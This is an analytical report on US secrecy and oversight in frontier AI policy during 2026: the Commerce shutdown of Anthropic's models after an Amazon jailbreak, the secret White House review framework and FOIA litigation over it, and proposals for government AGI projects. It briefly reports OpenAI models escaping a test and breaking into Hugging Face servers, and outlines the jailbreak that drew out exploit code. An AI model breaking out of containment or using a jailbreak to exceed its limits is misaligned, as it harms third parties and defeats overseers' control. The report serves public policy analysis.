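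Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security.

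The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

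Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The second, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown, was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to control access by every foreigner in the world.

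It was already doubtful that export law covers remote use of a model. The law firm Mayer Brown points to a bill before Congress that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. If the department already had that power, the bill would be largely unnecessary.

### The missing reason

Two press accounts of the letter seem to conflict, but both can be right. Reuters reported, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Lutnick acted because officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) states that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The regulation applies only where there is a risk of such use, so a letter that names the risk repeats the legal test without giving evidence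 that the test is met.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details and that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. Spoken evidence is hard to rebut or review because the company has no document to test and a later reviewer has no record of what officials claimed.

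Outsiders had to guess between at least two explanations. Most reports pointed to the Amazon jailbreak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the White House had raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. The two explanations call for different remedies, because better safeguards on Fable 5 would address a jailbreak but not a partner's existing access to Mythos.

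Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly, given what they knew that Friday. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. Officials had a report that someone had bypassed those safeguards, and they could not have known within hours how far the bypass went.

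Later evidence made the threat look smaller. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the one exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

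Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Those tests do not rule out that a more skilful attacker could have got more from the same bypass. Officials may have had evidence of this, or intelligence that somebody was trying, but they have not said so publicly. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, the company they restricted.

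On 18 June, six days after the shutdown, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The questions are a fair list of what even well-informed legislators did not know at that point. The members asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem, and who in the administration would decide when access could return. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the export control act requires for identifying emerging technologies. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

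The directive was apparently unclassified. The government did not release it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it. Without that leak and Anthropic's announcement, the public would have seen two popular models disappear and had to guess which law the government had used.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and cited significant progress in talks with Anthropic. The company no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The list was not public, but Semafor reported that it covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers had lost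 access to.

Semafor and the Washington Examiner both obtained this letter, which the Examiner reported in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), so the public again learned the terms from the press. An unnamed organisation on the list had an advantage over any competitor left off it, because it could use the most capable model available to look for flaws in its own software. The excluded competitor did not know how it could have qualified. Foreign governments had the same problem, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

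OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, also to a restricted group. The company said it had previewed the model's abilities to the government, and that officials had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It called this a short-term step that would lead to wider availability within weeks. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, which is somewhat stronger than OpenAI's wording because it implies that officials could reject partners, not just be told who they were.

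OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a published order, which left customers with little to challenge in court. Anthropic, by contrast, had received a letter that cited a regulation, which a customer could challenge. OpenAI may still have found the request hard to refuse, since it came while the government was keeping a rival's models off the market.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after the shutdown according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over extending it to the rest of its Glasswing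 partners.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) analyses the letter that ended the controls. In the letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for that decision and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

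Anthropic published its own account of what it had promised. It said it would give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, show them its threat intelligence reports before publication, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and take part in the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. Spencer Fane says the specific terms remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how closely this account matches what Commerce expects. If Commerce accuses the company of breaking a commitment, the public may not be able to judge the accusation.

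The administration defended its handling mainly by citing its speed. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said that in just two weeks the department had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Approval before a model goes back on sale is hard to distinguish from the preclearance that section 3 of the June order disclaims, although Commerce was using a different law.

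Commerce could have chosen a more public method once the emergency had passed. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under the export regulations' holding category for new technologies. Developers would then share an understanding of which models were likely to raise concerns. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

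### Talks with China

The public record is thinnest on diplomacy. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit that month, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, the Chinese account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control".

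The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

There may be a confidential text, or the leaders may have reached only an oral understanding. Bessent may also have made a general remark sound firmer than it was. Governments have good reason to negotiate in private, because neither side will try out a concession that the other might publish, but that reason is weaker once an official has announced the result. The missing wording matters because human involvement could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer sets the rules beforehand and the system chooses its own targets. An American commander would still have to follow the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons,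 which NSPM-11 had ordered the department to revise by 3 September, two months before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

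## Who has been able to see and challenge these decisions?

The White House completed its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models by its 1 August 2026 deadline. A small group of AI companies has since read it or heard officials explain it. Senators have sent letters asking about the review process, and an advocacy group has sued for a copy of the framework, but three months later the text was still secret.

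### The companies in the room

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios. On 4 August, White House staff presented the framework to a larger group. The group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Google also attended.

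An official had told Axios the day before that the text was complete, but Forlini's sources described the meeting as a review of the current draft. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials have given almost no public explanation. One official's remark about not "broadcasting" unclassified documents doesn't give a reason for the secrecy, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for a reason. Yet officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

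Outsiders learned of the contents from people briefed on the meeting. Axios reported that during the review of up to 30 days, a developer would keep its model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Several officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which leaves less time to change a model if the reviewers find something wrong.

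The limit on employees could matter a good deal. Nolan points out that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A strict limit on internal use might reduce that kind of risk, but only the companies know how strict the current limit is.

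### Objections from smaller developers

Companies outside the meeting complained that they could not decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Semafor reported worries in the industry that such firms might not volunteer their models for review. That would defeat part of the government's purpose, although Axios' sources thought many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework anyway.

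The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This spares their developers some regulatory work, and Nolan notes that it could also help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But smaller and open-source labs fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

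The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. According to the Daily Signal (2026), officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Its scope may therefore change without the public seeing either version.

The criticism came from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules for AI, complained that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries more about overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The two would probably disagree about what the framework should require, but neither can debate its actual terms.

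### Letters from senators

On 3 August, the day Axios reported that the framework was complete, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. The signatories were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published the letter, which contains nine questions.

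The senators asked what public standards the administration uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. They wanted to know how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk, and how they ensure that developers with similar models get similar treatment. They asked which laws the administration would rely on and whether it would again use export controls against foreigners inside the United States. They also asked what a company can do about a restriction, and whether it gets notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and an appeal.

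The senators' seventh question dealt with informal pressure. Officials might ask a developer to change a model and warn it, perhaps only in conversation, that refusing could lead to export controls. The senators asked what legal authority supports such requests and how officials record them to comply with FOIA and other laws. Without a record, there would be nothing for a journalist to request or a court to review.

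The senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models in June. Their main argument was that customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may switch to a Chinese one. As evidence, they said the share price of a Chinese lab on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown. The argument is plausible, but this evidence is weak because share prices rise for many reasons.

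In the letter, Warner and his colleagues asked which agencies evaluate models and who makes the decisions. Warner's signature is significant because, as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, he is one of the Gang of Eight. He may have learned more in classified briefings than the letter shows, but that group's right to be notified concerns covert action, not reviews of commercial products.

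In the August letter, they requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The deadline was in early September. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had asked in a new letter how much the industry had influenced the framework. They had reason to ask, because three leading developers had commented on rules that might apply to them and their competitors. Gold described the new letter as part of a sustained push for answers, so any private reply to the August letter had apparently not settled the matter.

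### A lawsuit for an unclassified document

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, instead filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). On 7 August it sent nearly identical requests to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and asked all four to expedite them. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than the standard 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to resubmit its request by other means, and the two departments did not respond to the request to expedite.

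Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the criteria for early access and the legal authority. It expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and the threshold for covered models. This was sensible because judges usually defer to officials about classified records, and the group had good reason to think the records it requested were unclassified.

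FOIA cases can last for years, but a review under the framework takes a month at most. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) therefore asked the court to order a search for records by 15 September and the release of any that could be disclosed by 30 September. The lawyers argued that every new model would otherwise pass through the review before anyone could examine the rules.

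Several outsiders supported the motion with sworn statements. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) is by the head of Legion LegalTech, which builds AI software for litigators and had sued the government in June. *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Chavez, 2026) is by a partner in a San Francisco firm that starts and funds AI companies. The lawyers argued that businesses and investors like these were making irreversible commitments under rules they could not see.

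Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with the disclosures that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis based on some 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity. Protect Democracy argued that outside researchers could not tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure. The comparison makes the industry look a little more open than it was, since OpenAI invited the evaluators and could choose what to show them. Still, the case shows that developers can quickly disclose a lot about a serious security failure.

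The science office soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) reproduced some of the greyed-out pages. He learned little except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint report filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, and that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

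### The refusal of 30 October

The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) is the source for these details. Its publisher, Bot Mutiny, is a small news site, but it worked from the government's letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it.

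| Record | Dated | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, and the government claimed it for everything except the draft order. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with an official's statement to Axios in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong or overlooked a classified passage, or officials may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows this even after a FOIA request arrives, if a senior official takes part and they consider each document separately.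 In that case, a judge might reasonably ask why officials had already shown the text to companies.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Here the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats to the government, partly by keeping their reports confidential. The Act seems unlikely to cover seven pages of rules that officials wrote themselves, though a passage might repeat something a company had reported.

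The claim under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, is stronger. The government said the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. Companies ordinarily keep such lists private, and foreign spies would want to know which organisations have early access to a model good at hacking. These reasons support withholding the names, but not the criteria for choosing the partners.

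Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including legal advice and communications with the president. It fits a draft order that officials discussed with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the completed framework less well, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that the exemption protects advice given before a decision, not the policy an agency adopts. The government could argue that the framework is still changing or that it reveals communications with the president.

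The draft order was also the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Officials may never have written a separate legal analysis, perhaps because they believe a voluntary programme needs no specific statute. The government listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

The public still learned some facts from this refusal. The first message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so they were deciding who got early access before they had completed the rules for it. Bot Mutiny describes the partners as "cleared" for access, which supports Semafor's description of OpenAI's early users as government-approved.

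Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its report on 6 November. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to reject the exemptions. If the group wins, it may receive the July 2026 rules only after officials have replaced them.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Until June 2026 the public could read some of the government's test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that succeeded Biden's AI Safety Institute, published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as recently as 1 May. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June report in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented Trump's order.

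Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's efforts to secure critical systems. But he asked officials to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American developers avoid them. The letter is evidence that people who want the NSA involved can still want public testing.

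The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then took over as acting head, Axios reported.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report published by ABC News in November, examined the centre's independence. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. It still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

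The claim about reporting rests on these two anonymous sources, who feared repercussions for current staff. The article does not identify the White House office or give an example of a changed finding. Critics worry that officials might soften the centre's conclusions to please the industry. Because the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if they did.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It could use both, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But an informal arrangement is a poor way to get these benefits, because outsiders cannot tell who instructs the staff or who is responsible for the results.

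The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It replied with a general statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership. In October Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Its leadership may matter more than its membership, because Clayton's appointment gives another intelligence official a central role in AI policy.

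### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. The five senators who wrote in August were in the minority and could only ask for answers, but Democratic-led committees will be able to demand documents and testimony.

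The exemptions claimed against Protect Democracy will not help the administration much against Congress, because FOIA states that it does not authorise withholding information from Congress. The executive has long interpreted this as covering committees and not individual members, which is one reason control of the committees matters. Officials could still claim executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications confidential. Contempt of Congress is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not normally prosecute officials who follow the president's instructions. Civil suits to enforce subpoenas are slow. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021.

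A committee might do better by seeking the framework from the companies. Several of them have seen it, and a promise of confidentiality to the government does not generally excuse a company from a congressional subpoena. The executive branch could try to intervene, as it did in 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for government letters requesting wiretaps without warrants and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The appeals court pressed the two branches to negotiate, and they eventually settled. A committee could probably get at least a private reading of the AI framework on similar terms, though its members might then be unable to discuss what they had read.

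Congress can also attach conditions to money. A voluntary review by existing staff costs little, so cutting its budget would not be much of a threat, and withholding something officials want is more effective. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel money for the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could also withhold travel money from the cyber director's office until the relevant committees receive the framework. The president would have to sign the bill, but vetoing a spending bill could shut down parts of the government.

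Some members want to go further and replace the arrangement by statute. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian-led federal system. Trahan argues that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The five senators also called for a public framework in law. Such a bill would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, so it would be harder to pass than a reporting condition in a budget.

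The administration particularly needs the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. GOLD EAGLE depends on this sharing. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official as saying at the programme's launch in July that without renewal of the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The law's protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Congress then extended them twice, most recently to 30 September 2026.

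When Protect Democracy sued, the next extension was uncertain. The Senate had voted to continue the protections until 11 December in a temporary spending bill. The House had left them out of its own spending bill, although it had put an extension in its annual defence bill. The government used the law to withhold records in late October, but this does not show which version prevailed, because the law still protects information that companies shared before a lapse.

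Another short extension would give the new Congress an early chance to bargain. Members could offer a longer renewal if the administration published GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation and list of participants, or at least gave them to the committees. Threatening to let the law expire would be riskier, since banks and hospitals also use its protections to warn each other about attacks. Democrats would probably find it easier to write the disclosure requirement into the renewal bill, which Trump would have a strong reason to sign.

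## What would a government-led AI project keep secret, and from whom?

Anthropic could tell the public about the June directive because it owned the models and nobody had classified them. A government-led AI project, in which the state directs or owns the development of the most advanced AI, could prevent such a disclosure. Supporters of such a project usually want it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people.

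### Two proposals from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did the most to spread the idea. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that made him widely known almost overnight, according to Fortune (2025). In a chapter called "The Project", he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs and cloud providers to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, without the government seizing them, and to work with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

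Aschenbrenner wanted the tightest protection for model weights and for training methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. The few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought Congress would probably have to take part, because the project would cost trillions of dollars and need checks and balances, but he relied mostly on existing checks. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes his remark that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years" and reads Aschenbrenner's essay as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner presented his main claim as a forecast, though he also argued that the project was necessary.

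The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended in November 2024 that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their orders top priority with suppliers. The recommendation did not specify which agency would run the project or what the project would classify. The Decoder reports a related proposal to bar Chinese investors from board seats and information rights in strategic technology companies, which would keep some company secrets from China even if Congress never created the project.

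### A plan with missing passages

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for their company, Gladstone AI, and then set out a much more detailed plan in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They would put the Department of Energy in charge because it has expertise in supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. Most of the energy and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project from day to day. Companies would therefore build the AI, while the department supervised at a high level and closely monitored security, control of the AI, and the chain of command.

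The plan itself is partly secret. Harris and Harris blanked out passages in the public version and randomised the length of the blanks, so readers cannot tell how much is missing. One blank hides the details of the "denial capabilities" that they call a key objective of the project. They also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI efforts from the start. Readers can therefore learn who would supervise the project and how it would be funded, but not exactly what it would do to other countries.

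The project's existence would be hard to hide from China, the main adversary. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that China would notice its energy use. Spreading the computers over several states would not solve this, because intelligence specialists thought the links between sites would be too vulnerable. If American officials refused to confirm the project's existence, they would mainly be hiding it from Americans. Harris and Harris still prefer remote sites, partly because local records and FOIA requests could reveal details useful to an attacker. A nearby town would need some of the same records to find out how much water and power the site used.

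Money is the other difficulty. In 2025 the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris would therefore let private investors keep paying to make the AI more capable, in return for profits from any model the project judged safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight. Congress would have to approve the government's share, preferably as "no-year" money that agencies can carry over from year to year. Harris and Harris acknowledge that this gives up some of Congress's power over the budget.

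The funding split would weaken Congress in another way. A committee that objected to the project could cut off only the public money, which pays for the safeguards, while investors kept paying for the AI.

Harris and Harris want overseers to talk directly and constantly to researchers, because they heard repeatedly that labs use policy staff to filter what officials learn. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. But the plan leaves basic questions open, such as how many people must approve a major decision and which decisions count as major. Their model is nuclear command. They write that some base commanders have authority to launch, but the last formal delegation of that authority apparently ended in 1992.

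### A project that can stop itself

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes a more extreme arrangement, in which the government controls AGI development directly. The government might take control through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this without Congress or the courts agreeing. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise.

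Much of the design is meant to get bad news to leaders quickly. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings could travel over a system modelled on CRITIC, a network set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even a junior engineer could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A board given legal powers by Congress would have to approve the riskiest steps.

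Outsiders would see little of this. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could cover it in its twice-yearly reports to Congress, which become public within 60 days without the parts that would harm national security. Hastings-Woodhouse would also put one team outside the secure core to develop ways of checking whether countries are complying with an AI treaty. That team could work under lighter clearance rules and with foreign partners, since a verification method is of little use if the other side cannot examine it.

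Hastings-Woodhouse has the project prepare a response to an internal power grab but leaves the wider danger of concentrated power out of scope. The paper therefore deals better with how a secret project might keep control of its AI than with how the country might control the project.

### Arguments from 2026

Some newer proposals would spread ownership among countries. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a project run jointly by several governments, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought describes this as work in progress that it does not plan to continue. One advantage of a treaty over a classified directive is that senators would have to vote on its terms, normally in public. But partner governments would set conditions on the secrets they shared, as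 they do with intelligence, and Congress might have trouble getting material that a foreign partner wanted to withhold.

Other writers have argued about ownership itself. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to "oligarchs". Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and describes such calls as a familiar reaction to every major technological revolution. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the nuclear analogies behind many of these proposals are misdirecting AI policy.

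### The programmes that exist

People use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" loosely. Epoch AI, a research group, identifies three features that cover most of what they mean: the US government starts the project, the project consolidates private resources such as computing power, and it spends a share of national income similar to what the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme spent at its peak. No public American programme has all three.

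The Genesis Mission comes closest in name. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. According to BrianFagioli's summary of the order in *Trump Launches Genesis Mission, a Manhattan Project-Level AI Push*, the mission combines the Energy Department's supercomputers, national laboratories and scientific data with new AI models on one platform, to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and microelectronics. It is a science programme that does not take over the AI companies or aim to build AGI. The companies can join as partners, and by December 2025 the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

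The order heavily emphasizes classification controls and export restrictions. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because several of the laboratories design nuclear weapons and hold Restricted Data. The order requires the energy secretary to report on the mission to the president every year, while Congress keeps its usual power over the department's budget.

The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee plans for advanced AI but does not build it. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 2026, with the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its leaders. The committee must study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and work out how the military should adopt, govern and limit it. It must report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027.

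NSPM-11 may matter more than either, even though it created no single project. A president who wanted one could start with the in-house AI development and high-security computing sites that the memorandum provides for.

| Proposal or programme | Who runs it | What is secret | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's "The Project" (2024) | Labs and cloud companies, under the security agencies | Weights, training methods, core research | Pays, and provides checks that he does not specify |
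| US-China Commission (2024) | Companies under executive contracts | Left open | Establishes and funds it |
| Harris and Harris (2025) | Companies, supervised by the Energy Department | Weights, research, site details, operations against rivals | Funds security, control and oversight |
| Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) | The government directly | The secure core; treaty verification could be more open | Gives a board legal powers, receives inspectors' reports |
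| Forethought's international project (2026) | Several governments | Would depend on the partners' terms | Senate vote, if the United States joined by treaty |
| Genesis Mission (exists) | Energy Department | Nuclear and other classified research | Controls the department's budget |
| AI futures committee (exists) | Senior Pentagon officials | Its deliberations, where officials classify them | Created it, receives its report |

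### What is known about China

Most of the American proposals rest on a race with China, yet there appears to be no public evidence of a single Chinese state project to build AGI. Much of how Beijing directs AI is public. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and companies must register public chatbots with a regulator that publishes lists of them.

Harris and Harris collect signs of closer and less open control by the Chinese state. DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, reportedly made some employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might be trade secrets or even state secrets. Local officials reportedly phoned headhunters and told them to stop trying to recruit its staff. Would-be investors reportedly had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first. If these reports are right, the Chinese state can guard a company's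 knowledge without owning the company. China's revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked.

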